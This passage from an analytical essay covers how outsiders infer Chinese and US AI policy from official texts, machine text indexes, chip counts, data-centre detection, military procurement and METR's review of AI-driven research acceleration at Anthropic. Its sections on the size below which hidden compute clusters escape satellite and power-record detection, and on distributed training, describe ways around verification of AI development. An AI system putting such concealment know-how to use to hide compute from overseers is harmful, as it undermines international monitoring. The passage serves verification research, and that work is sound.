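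The remedies Qing Yuan proposes are also mild for such a danger. They include red lines, systems for monitoring and emergency response, and keeping AI under human control. But the essay recommends starting international work with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. It does not propose limiting training or stopping AI from improving itself.

### A policy shift or the journal's own view

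One reading of the essay is that Chinese leaders have come to take loss of control seriously, and that a Party journal is preparing officials for tighter policy. George's reasoning gives this some support. Officials have spent years hearing that AI will drive growth, so a turn towards restraint would need explaining.

The sequence of earlier texts also fits. In January 2026 the People's Daily printed a conversation about superintelligence between its commentator Peng Fei and the scientist Zeng Yi. In July Zeng told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that there had always been a risk of AI replacing people and causing human extinction (观察者网, *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在*, 2026). Later that month the state news agency Xinhua attributed a warning about AI turning on humans to the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. In September a Global Times report attributed similar fears to researchers at Anthropic (translated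 in Cowhig, *2026*, 2026). By November a Party journal was printing the warning without attributing it to a scientist or a foreigner.

On the other reading, Qiushi's editors accepted a forceful sentence that reflected no decision by the leadership. The idea was already common. On 28 September, Stan (2026) had reported in *The window for action may close* that Hinton, fellow AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic had warned of an intelligence explosion. Someone writing a survey of AI risks seven weeks later could have borrowed the idea. The Qiushi sentence comes at the end of a paragraph about deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, and it supports the paragraph's argument that no country can manage these risks alone.

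That argument suggests a third possibility, that the warning is meant to strengthen China's case for its own institutions. Qing Yuan goes on to promote the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in 2026, and to criticise unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive clubs. The warning also appeared three days before Xi met Trump, though the journal's printing schedule could explain that. Officials can sincerely fear a danger and still use it as a bargaining argument, so this motive doesn't rule out a policy shift.

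More publications of this kind will not show which of these readings is right. On 27 November, Qiushi's website reran the first part of the essay, including the survival warning, under a new title. Editors who liked the essay would do this with or without instructions from above. A stronger signal would be the same warning in a higher-ranking text, such as a published speech by Xi, a Central Committee decision or a State Council document. An even stronger signal would be a binding rule that only makes sense if officials fear loss of control, such as a clause in the draft AI law requiring developers to report systems that improve themselves.

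Suppose an analyst put the chance of a policy shift at 10% before the essay appeared, and thinks the essay is twice as likely if the shift is real as if it isn't. The odds rise from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of about 18%. The analyst then gives a higher-ranking text a 60% chance of repeating the survival warning by the end of 2027 if the shift is real, and a 10% chance if it isn't. A repeat would multiply the odds by six and raise the probability to about 57%, while no repeat by then would lower it to about 9%. The inputs are guesses, but a ratio of about two seems fair for the essay. Its language is new for Qiushi, which raises the ratio, but the unknown author, the mild remedies and the absence of Xi's endorsement lower it.

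### Reading Washington from Beijing

A Chinese analyst studying American policy in the autumn of 2026 had many statements from President Trump to read. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. The next day, as jacquesthibs recounts, he announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails".

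The rules for reading Chinese statements work poorly for Trump's remarks. A Chinese leader's published text has normally gone through many drafts, so its wording reflects some agreement among officials. Trump often improvises, so reading his remarks the same way would suggest a leadership that changes its line every few weeks. His remarks rank highest because of his office, but an executive order drafted by lawyers is better evidence of what agencies will do.

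The actions were more consistent than the statements. On 29 September, fifteen days after the "hoax" remark, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies, whose commitments under it were voluntary. On 4 October he announced a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

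Together these acts suggest that the government wants some safety measures from the companies but does not want to impose them by law. Most of Trump's statements are compatible with that. "Guardrails" can mean voluntary commitments, which an opponent of "robust regulation" can accept, and a president who thinks the risk of extinction is a hoax may still worry about cyberattacks. An analyst who relied only on the September remark would probably have considered the accord very unlikely.

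The rule about set phrases could badly mislead a Chinese reader of US documents. An executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence", which was the administration's new name for all AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order left the legal definition unchanged. A Chinese reader could still conclude that the US had adopted superintelligence as a goal, because a new official phrase of this kind might mean that in a Chinese document.

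Some Chinese commentators already give more weight to the US government's actions than to the president's remarks. In an essay of 23 September on AI and world order, Zhou Li (周力) concludes that Washington is tightening state control and adjusting its long-standing laissez-faire policy. Zhou's evidence includes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's efforts to get leading AI companies to discuss placing about 5% of their shares in a vehicle the government would designate. Zhou also contrasts reports that American forces used generative AI to select targets in Iran with the Defense Department's decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Zhou sees deep contradictions inside the government over who controls AI.

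Zhou is right to treat Washington as several actors. But the conclusion about state control goes further than the evidence, because the share proposal was still under discussion and a 5% stake would not normally let the government choose what a company trains. The accord, which came six days later, did not settle the question of state control either, since it increased the White House's involvement but left the companies' commitments voluntary.

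Analysts of China and of the United States thus tend to make different mistakes. China publishes so few authoritative statements about its fears of AI that an American analyst can build a theory on one sentence in Qiushi. American analysts therefore need to wait for a second, higher-ranking text before changing a forecast much. The United States produces so many statements that a Chinese analyst can find a quotation from a president, a Treasury secretary, a general or a senator to support almost any theory. To avoid this, Chinese analysts need to decide beforehand which statements and acts will count, and then ignore much of what the president says. For the accord, one test is whether all six companies have hired their auditors by 31 December.

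## Detecting policy change in newspaper text by machine

Software can check far more text for changes in official wording than any analyst could read. The best-known attempt to do this for China is the Policy Change Index, which the economists Julian TszKin Chan and Weifeng Zhong built from the People's Daily. *Reading China* (Chan and Zhong 2018) explains the method and compares the index with Chinese history from 1951 to early 2019.

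### Learning what belongs on the front page

The data are 1,910,989 articles, almost everything the newspaper printed between 15 May 1946 and 31 March 2019. About 11.8% appeared on the front page.

Chan and Zhong track the Chinese leadership's policy priorities by training a model to predict which People's Daily articles appear on the front page. The Party's Publicity Department controls the newspaper, leaders revise drafts, and the most important editorials need the general secretary's approval, so the front page is a reasonable guide to what the leadership cares about. Using page numbers as labels also avoids having experts read a large sample of articles and record the priority each one implies, which would be expensive and would bring the experts' own theories about Chinese politics into the data. As long as the priorities hold steady, a model trained on enough articles should be able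 to predict which ones belong on the front page without being given the priorities. If its predictions suddenly get much worse or much better, the priorities may have changed.

For each quarter, the calculation goes like this:

1. Take all the articles from the previous five years. Use 80% of them to train and tune a neural network that guesses, from an article's text and a few details such as its length, whether it appeared on the front page.
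2. Test the network on the other 20%, and then on the articles from the new quarter.
3. Score both tests and take the absolute difference. This is the index for the quarter.

Simple accuracy would be a poor score, because a model that never guessed "front page" would be right about 88% of the time. Chan and Zhong use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's front-page guesses that are right) with recall (the share of real front-page articles that it finds):

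F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the held-out articles from the five years include 1,000 from the front page. The model labels 900 articles as front-page and gets 684 right, so precision is 0.76, recall is 0.684 and F1 is 0.72. The new quarter has 400 front-page articles. The model labels 300 as front-page and gets 210 right, so precision is 0.70, recall is 0.525 and F1 is 0.60. The index is |0.72 − 0.60| = 0.12.

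The absolute value is needed because a change in priorities can raise or lower the score. The score fell in early 2004 because the model had been trained on articles from years of market reform, and articles about poverty, social security and support for farmers were now reaching the front page when it predicted they would not. In early 1993 the score rose. Reformists and conservatives had been fighting for years, so an article in favour of reform might make the front page one day and not the next. Once the reformists were winning, the model predicted the placement of such articles more accurately.

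Chan and Zhong call the method "language-free" because a researcher who knows no Chinese could calculate the index. But the index measures only the size of a change. To find out what had changed in 1993 and 2004, they had to sample articles and sort them by topic themselves.

### Hits and misses

Chan and Zhong report that the index jumped months before four major shifts: the Great Leap Forward of 1958, Mao's drive for rapid industrialisation; the economic reforms of 1978; the faster reforms of 1993; and the slowdown in reform under Hu Jintao in the mid-2000s. It also jumped in early 2013, before Xi Jinping launched one initiative to revive Maoist ideology and another to renew market reform.

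The index did not predict the Cultural Revolution in 1966 or the four-trillion-yuan stimulus of 2008. It never detected the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989 or the pause in reform that followed.

This is a good list, but Chan and Zhong drew it up knowing what had happened. They compiled a chronology from well-known histories and looked for spikes ahead of the events, without first defining a spike or saying how early a warning could come and still count. Their choice of dates also makes the index's warnings look earlier. The chronology dates the faster reforms to November 1993, several months after the spike, but the spike came after the Party endorsed the slogan "Socialist Market Economy" in October 1992, which the chronology also records. Similarly, in *The “Value” of Propaganda*, Chan and Zhong put the warning of the slow-down five quarters ahead of the 2005 policy, but Hu had already introduced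 that policy's slogan in September 2004.

They also report no "major false alarms", which is hard to check without a definition of "major". The number of false alarms matters because some spikes would precede an event by chance. The chronology has twelve events after the index begins. If a spike succeeds whenever an event follows within two years, about a third of the quarters since 1951 qualify, so a randomly timed spike has roughly a one-in-three chance of success. Four successes from four spikes would then happen by luck only about 1 time in 80, while four successes from twelve spikes is what we would expect from luck. A one-year limit would make chance successes less likely, but it would exclude the warning that came five quarters ahead.

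Another weakness is the word embedding, which turns each word into numbers reflecting how writers use it. Chan and Zhong used one that other researchers had trained on the People's Daily from 1946 to 2017, so the model for 1958 drew on how people would use words decades later. They acknowledge this in a footnote and explain that an embedding trained only on earlier text would have been of lower quality. The later text probably didn't create the spikes, since the embedding contains no page numbers and affects both scores, but nobody could have calculated the same index in 1958.

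Outsiders would struggle to settle these doubts because Chan and Zhong have published their code but cannot release the newspaper data. They also warn that results will change as the models improve, so today's chart may show a different value for a past date than the one they published at the time.

Predictions made before the event are better evidence. In early 2019, while the United States was pressing China to make structural changes to its economy, the index rose, and the articles behind the rise stressed state direction of the economy. Chan and Zhong predicted that Beijing would not give way. The Mercatus Center's *How the Policy Change Index Can Help Us Understand China's Next Moves* reports that the talks collapsed two weeks later and that many American experts had expected the pressure to work. It also says the index detected a new emphasis on military power in 2020, a few months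 before Chinese jets crossed the median line of the Taiwan Strait. However, Zhong worked at the Mercatus Center, and two selected successes are weaker evidence than a list of every spike and what followed it.

### Campaigns and secrets

Chan and Zhong acknowledge that their index may miss anything the government does not publicise in advance, which is the most important limit for predicting undisclosed AI policy. Mao, for example, began the Cultural Revolution as a covert operation against his opponents. The 2008 stimulus responded to a financial crisis that Beijing had not foreseen. In June 1989 the government did not want to discuss what it was doing, and on the day of the crackdown the People's Daily ran only one article about it, barely a hundred words long.

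The index is therefore much better at detecting public campaigns than secrets. A secret AI programme needs no public preparation, so the index would probably stay flat whether or not one existed, and a flat reading has a likelihood ratio of about 1. *All the Chinese President's Men*, a newsletter from the Policy Change Index project, reported that the index was near its all-time low in mid-2024. This was some evidence that no big public campaign was coming, but almost no evidence about secret AI programmes.

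Even a public change in AI policy could move the index too little to notice, because the index covers every subject in the newspaper. In another invented quarter, the newspaper runs 400 front-page articles, and the model picks 350 and gets 270 right, for an F1 of 0.72. If ten unexpected articles about AI replace ten that the model had picked correctly, F1 falls to 0.69 and the index rises by less than 0.03. Ten extra front-page articles would be striking to anyone who follows Chinese AI policy, but the rise in the index could be mistaken for noise. An analyst interested only in AI would do better to count the AI articles.

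### Hong Kong and the Tiananmen timeline

In 2019, during mass protests in Hong Kong, Chan and Zhong built a second index to judge whether Beijing was about to send in the army. *Predicting Authoritarian Crackdowns* (Chan and Zhong, 2020) describes how they trained a model to predict a sentence's date from its wording, using 155 People's Daily articles about the Tiananmen protests published between 26 April and 4 June 1989. This works because the newspaper's language grew steadily harsher as the crackdown approached, with "demonstrators" becoming "rioters". Chan and Zhong then used the model to assign a 1989 date to each day of articles about Hong Kong. A date closer to 4 June was meant to indicate that a crackdown was nearer.

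On 3 August 2019 the index stood at 10 May 1989. Two days later it reached 26 May, nine days before the crackdown. It returned to 26 May in mid-November, as fighting between protesters and police worsened. The paper concluded in December that the crisis was "far from over".

Beijing imposed a national security law in mid-2020 rather than launching a Tiananmen-style military crackdown, and Freedom House soon advised readers what to watch for under the law in *Hong Kong warning signs, US protest coverage, citizen defiance (June 2020)* (2020). The index correctly indicated that Beijing's hostility was serious, but it was designed to detect a different kind of repression. Chan and Zhong's conference slides, *Predicting Authoritarian Crackdowns* (2021), list two assumptions behind the method. The first is that a well-formed precedent exists. The second, which failed in this case, is that the government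 is following the same "playbook".

Chan and Zhong never gave a probability, which they say isn't feasible for so rare an event, so it is hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong. The scale also makes almost any protest look dangerous, because it covers only the six weeks before the killings and has no value that means no crackdown is coming. According to the project's website, Policy Change Index, the index stayed within three weeks of the crackdown date throughout 2019, but the reading of 10 May was 25 days before that date.

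The best check on the index was Hong Kong's smaller protest movement of 2014, which ended without a military crackdown. The index never went past 17 May 1989 for those protests and drifted down to 5 May. In 2019 it went past 17 May only about a quarter of the time, so on most days the 2019 protests had a reading that the 2014 protests could also have produced.

A more recent study, *Predicting Taiwan Strait Crises Using Propaganda* (Hsu and Zhong, 2025), used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to rate People's Daily articles for hostility towards Taiwan and the United States and for the prospect of military action. Hsu and Zhong rewrote their prompts until the ratings fitted the crisis of 1995–96, then used those prompts on articles from 2022 to 2024. The largest change in the ratings came shortly before Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022.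 Because the later articles were not used to tune the prompts, this is a fairer test than matching spikes to past events. But the study covered only five sets of events, and the press had reported Pelosi's plans before she arrived, so the ratings may have reflected a dispute that was already public.

### Language models and policy documents

Newspapers are only a small part of what Chinese officials publish. *Decoding China's Industrial Policies* (Fang, Li and Lu, 2025) uses language models to extract the aims, target industries and policy tools from 3 million central, provincial and municipal documents dating from 2000 to 2022. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2025) traces 115,679 separate policies through 3.7 million documents and finds that Chinese policymaking has historically been highly decentralised. Projects like these describe what governments have already published,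 so an analyst still has to infer what comes next.

*PolicyLLM* (2026) tested how well language models understand Chinese and American policy texts. It found them strong on calculations and concrete scenarios, but weaker on abstract or ambiguous policy and on Chinese texts. *POLIS-Bench* (2025), a test in Chinese and English, found that commercial chat models wrote fluently but tended to be less accurate than reasoning models in complex cases. These weaknesses matter here because the Chinese passages that analysts argue about are usually ambiguous.

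The most relevant test comes from *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026), which uses 1,000 pairs of passages from Chinese policy documents. For each pair, a reader has to decide whether the later passage continues the earlier policy, expands it, restricts it, reverses it or concerns something else. This can be difficult even for a careful reader, because officials often disguise a reversal. When China lifted its Zero-COVID restrictions in 2022, for example, officials presented the change in terms of economic growth and social stability.

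Two experts gave the same answer for 75.6% of a sample of 119 pairs. Some of that agreement was due to chance, so Chang and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The experts scored 0.53. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 all scored below 0.3 against the benchmark's labels. These models are at least a year old, so newer ones may do better. A much smaller model, Qwen3-14B, reached 0.52 after training on the experts' labels.

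The labels behind this apparently human-level performance are doubtful. The first annotators used a loose rule for deciding whether two passages concerned the same policy, and the researchers later tightened it. When one expert relabelled 117 difficult pairs under the stricter rule, the trained model scored only 0.11 against the new labels, while GPT-5 scored 0.26. Some of the trained model's success evidently came from copying the first annotators' habits.

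Chang and colleagues then ran their trained classifier on AI policy. Of about 65,000 pairs of AI-related passages from the Xi years, it labeled 1,147 as expansions, 86 as restrictions and 18 as reversals. The rest were continuations or, in 93% of cases, unrelated. The researchers conclude that China has not tightened its AI policy as steadily as Western media often suggest.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the labels. "Expansion" covers stricter requirements as well as bigger subsidies, and "restriction" covers relaxed obligations. A rule that made more companies register their algorithms would count as an expansion, although most people would call it tightening. The small counts are also sensitive to classification errors. If the classifier wrongly labeled one in a thousand of the roughly 61,000 unrelated pairs as restrictions, those errors would add about 60 restrictions, most of the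 total it found.

The classifier found a change of direction in 9.7% of national pairs but only 1.6% of provincial ones, which suggests that central documents are the better place to look for revisions. Local documents can still show where a policy began, as with the local experiments that preceded AI+. These results don't cover secret policy, because the collection leaves out classified documents and internal Party papers.

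Researchers have also applied these methods to Western governments. *MDAF* (2026) collected 38,651 official web pages about China from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, covering January 2009 to February 2025. A Chinese analyst could use such a collection to track how American agencies write about Chinese AI. But the United States has no equivalent of the People's Daily, and Chan and Zhong say that indexes built from US newspapers would not predict US policy. They suggest looking instead for legislators who start to sound like their opponents, since a politician planning an unusual vote may need to justify it to constituents first. The method might give Beijing some warning of a vote in Congress on AI, but much less warning of a decision the White House makes in private.

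## Estimating AI projects from chips, buildings, power and purchases

Even a secret AI programme needs physical resources. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, buildings to house them and as much electricity as a town uses, and outsiders can count or photograph some of this. Such evidence mostly shows what a state is able to do. To learn about its policy, an analyst needs signs that someone in authority chose one use for the hardware over another.

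### Counting the chips

AI chips are unusually easy to count because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. An analyst can estimate total production and then subtract the chips with known owners.

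Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how large a hidden AI cluster could be using figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed about 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, a mix of smaller companies and unknowns. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. A hidden cluster can't contain more chips than are unaccounted for, so they treat a million as an approximate upper bound on its size.

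The bound is loose in both directions. It is probably far too high for any single site, because it assumes that one owner has all the missing chips and keeps them in one place. At about a kilowatt per chip, that cluster would draw a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, and somebody would almost certainly notice.

It could also be too low. The production total is itself an estimate, and if it is 5% short, another million chips are uncounted. A more serious problem is that the account lists chips by owner, not by location. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the world's chips, or about 3 million, so about 17 million are somewhere else. Most of these are presumably doing ordinary commercial work in places the catalogue was not meant to cover. But a government could order a company to lend it some of them for a secret project, and they would still appear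 in the account under the company's name. For a state with large technology companies, this would probably be easier than smuggling chips.

An analyst can therefore learn little about policy from a country's total number of chips, but can learn more from how the country distributes them. In ChinaTalk's debate, for example, the sceptic pointed to how thinly China had spread its new chips. If a central body moved 100,000 chips from several companies to one developer, the national total would stay the same, but an analyst would have good evidence of a priority programme.

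### Finding the buildings

Epoch AI built its catalogue by taking candidate sites from public sources and earlier research, then confirming the details with building permits, company documents and satellite images. The most useful feature in the images is the cooling equipment, which changes with the size of the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten measure size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

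| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power draw | What outsiders can detect if nobody hides the site |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Satellites find it reliably |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Satellites mostly find it, thanks to its large cooling plant |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Its cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | It fits in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside |

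A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs a building of only about 2,000 square metres, but it gives off enough heat to require cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough to attract attention.

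The 10-megawatt limit rests on a single test. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier to identify data centres, and it found every one in his sample that drew more than 10 megawatts. It missed all four below that level, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier's real limit could lie anywhere in that range. Four misses are also too few to show that the classifier can't detect small sites, because one that found half of them would miss all four about one time in sixteen. The detection rate also leaves out false alarms, which would matter a great deal in a search across a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure comes from one piece of open research and that intelligence agencies may do better.

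Electricity records can help identify data centres, which draw power steadily day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. But aluminium smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. A hidden facility drawing 0.1 megawatts would be hard to pick out among millions of ordinary business customers. Utilities hold the records, so the host government can request them, but a foreign analyst will rarely see them.

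All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Deliberate concealment makes detection harder at every size. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could fully rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider one of 100,000 difficult to conceal. A thorough search that finds nothing is therefore decent evidence against a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents, but almost no evidence against one of 1,000.

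Together, the chip account and the detection results limit a hidden programme more tightly than either does alone. A million missing chips could sit at one site that satellites would very likely find, or at a hundred sites of 10,000 chips, each with builders and staff who might talk. However, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that advances in distributed training will let many data centres work as one, and that several sites with around 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. This is one reason they prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings.

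Even a visible data centre reveals only part of a policy. It is expensive and slow to build, so its owner evidently expects to need it, but the same chips can be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Intercepting the site's external communications may not show which, because the distinctive traffic of a training run stays on the internal network. Documents about the site are often more informative than the building, since they can show that a ministry paid for it or gave it priority on the grid, both of which are state decisions. A Chinese analyst looking at the United States can find many giant data centres, but most belong to private companies, and a company's investment in expected demand is poor evidence of what the US government has decided.

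### What the PLA asks to buy

Analysts can read the purpose of a military purchase in its notice, which they can't do with a building. The newest large study of these notices, by Probasco and colleagues, draws on more than 9,000 AI-related PLA requests from 2023 and 2024. They selected these from a larger set using keyword searches and a language model, translated them with a language model, and then read a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese originals.

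Many of the requests are for ways to find American ships and submarines or counter American satellites. Others are for software to help commanders make decisions, which the PLA sees partly as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. One is for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Another is for an "intelligent deepfake system" that would collect open-source video, audio and text in at least ten languages. The PLA is also seeking software to do the same kind of work as its American observers, including tracking foreign policy changes and think tank reports and predicting how events will develop.

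Most of the requests have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues infer that these are for experiments and prototypes, which seems right. The notices are therefore good evidence that the PLA has a policy of trying AI almost everywhere, but much weaker evidence that it has decided to rely on AI in combat.

The sample leaves out some important purchases. None of the 9,000 requests was for a major weapons system, so the PLA must buy those some other way. The public notices were meant largely for companies that had not worked with the military before, which is probably also why they are so explicit. Established defence contractors can learn what the PLA wants without them. The sample also contains no classified projects. The study does not count requests by technique or task, because many were too vague or covered several at once, so it can't show whether the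 PLA cares more about submarines than satellites. Its interpretations are hard to check because the requests are no longer online and, given their sensitivity, it cites none individually.

Contract awards show who got the work. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, published in September 2025, covers 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years, with 1,560 different winners, and concentrates on the 338 organisations that won at least twice. State-owned enterprises and research institutions with long-standing military ties still dominate the top of the list. But according to the study's executive summary, companies from outside the traditional defence sector won 764 contracts, more than either of those groups, and two-thirds of these companies were founded after 2010. Beijing has long said that it wants civilian technology companies to supply the military,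 a policy it calls military-civil fusion. The awards let outsiders check whether this policy is working, and suggest that it is, at least for smaller contracts.

Comparing these figures with older ones doesn't give a reliable growth rate. An earlier CSET study found 343 AI-related equipment contracts among more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020. The newer total is about eight times as large, but it covers two years instead of one, and the studies drew on different collections of documents. Some of the increase is probably real, since language models barely existed as products in 2020.

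Two committees of the US House of Representatives used the same kind of evidence in November 2026, citing procurement records in which the Chinese military sought servers able to run the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), the records also cover cyber training exercises and the writing of medical notes. The committees' Republican chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work, so they had a reason to stress the military connection. Anyone can download DeepSeek and Qwen, so the military's interest in them doesn't show that their makers are cooperating. The committees also found that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit repeatedly visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, a leading AI developer, most recently in August. These visits may be more telling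 because they are evidence of contact, though nobody has disclosed what the visitors discussed.

### People and papers

Hiring can expose a project before it produces anything. A laboratory that suddenly recruits chip engineers or people with security clearances is probably planning a new project. But companies recruit the same engineers for commercial reasons, and a small project leaves few traces because it employs few people. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for verifying AI agreements, and only two include monitoring where researchers work.

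Published papers give more detail, but they are an unrepresentative sample. A PLA unit wrote about using GPT-3.5, and *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Chinese defence researchers have also used Anthropic's models. Superiors who let researchers publish such work presumably did not consider it very secret, so the most sensitive work is probably not in published papers.

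When researchers stop publishing, an analyst can compare them with colleagues who have no state connections. Commercial secrecy could explain why a whole field stops publishing, but it is a weaker explanation if only the researchers with military ties stop, as American nuclear physicists did during the Second World War.

### Released models and the Chinese lag

A released model sets a minimum for what its developer can do. If the developer also publishes the weights, the numbers that make the model work, outsiders can run it on their own machines and test it for as long as they like, checking things such as how well it writes code and which political questions it avoids. The release is also a modest policy signal. As long as Chinese companies keep giving away their best models, Beijing has evidently not decided to treat all of them as secrets. If the releases stopped, the reason could be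 a new rule or a company's wish to charge for its product.

Analysts also use released models to estimate how far China is behind the United States. One way is to take a Chinese model's score on a set of tests and find how many months earlier an American model reached it. The estimate depends on the tests, since a model can be close behind in general knowledge and much further behind in cybersecurity.

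A comparison between a Chinese model with downloadable weights and an American model without them partly reflects the difference between open and closed models. The Chinese developer may also have a closed model that is better than its open one.

Unreleased models add a further complication. Suppose a Chinese model matches an American model that came out some months earlier. The gap between the dates on which the two laboratories finished them is:

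true lag = public lag + American holding time − Chinese holding time

The holding time is how long a developer keeps a finished model before releasing it. Suppose the public lag is three months. If American developers hold their models for five months and Chinese developers for one, China is really seven months behind. If the Americans hold theirs for two months and the Chinese for six, the public lag is still three months, but China is a month ahead. Real holding times vary from model to model. A government that told its developers to keep their best models secret would appear further behind, even though its policy had become more worrying.

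A lag of a given number of months also represents a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. If the leader starts improving twice as fast, a three-month lag covers as much progress as a six-month lag did before. An outsider who sees a steady lag could easily miss that the gap in ability has doubled.

### What outsiders missed at Anthropic

Evidence from inside one American company shows how misleading estimates made from outside can be. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

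They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. An analyst watching chips and data centres could therefore have tracked Anthropic's computing power perfectly and seen no reason to expect the speed-up.

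Released models would not have helped much. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and had otherwise kept its old pace, but internal models made that argument untenable. Even specialists underestimated the change. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one.

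Anthropic's official statements were closer to the truth, but still low. In its public risk report in August, the company acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, but put the effect below a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with a private version, read by METR, that gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a speedup above two "seems plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but an analyst in Beijing could reasonably have taken it to mean well below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models had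 plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The published findings are hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the material could speed up other developers. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow Anthropic down, which are among the things a rival government would most want to know. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Pip White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

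The factor of two is also less certain than the headlines suggest. It is based on a combined benchmark score that had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny notes that other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding models from all developers gave 1.4. About six weeks before METR published, Anthropic had given an estimate of at least 1.5 in a document released with its Opus 5.5 model. A careful reader of company documents could therefore have got the direction right and the size roughly right, but someone counting chips could not have.

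This evidence comes from a single company, which invited evaluators in and let them publish a conclusion. A Chinese laboratory working under state secrecy would probably reveal less to outsiders, so American estimates of its unreleased models should have wide error bars. METR's visit also left open an important policy question, which is how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had planned to check this, but the company dropped that part of the work midway, before METR reached any conclusion.

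## Forecasting panels, bargaining models and simulated leaders

One way to forecast what a rival government will choose from official texts, chips and purchase notices is to ask a panel of people for probabilities and average them. Another is to estimate what each faction in the government wants and calculate the likely compromise. Since about 2023, CIA analysts have also been able to question chatbots that answer as foreign leaders.

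### Eleven people on Washington's role

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour online workshop in 2025. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy estimated the chance that the US government would lead the development of advanced AI. The experts' previous employers included the Defense Department, the CIA, an Energy Department laboratory and two large AI companies.

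The organisers defined advanced AI as a system that makes research on AI algorithms ten times faster. Participants had to assume that such a system would first appear in the United States by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop the training and acquired the finished model. The power to halt a company's training run was not enough on its own, nor was the right to a copy of the model.

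The workshop used a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". It is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see each other's answers and revise their own, but IDEA doesn't require them to reach a consensus.

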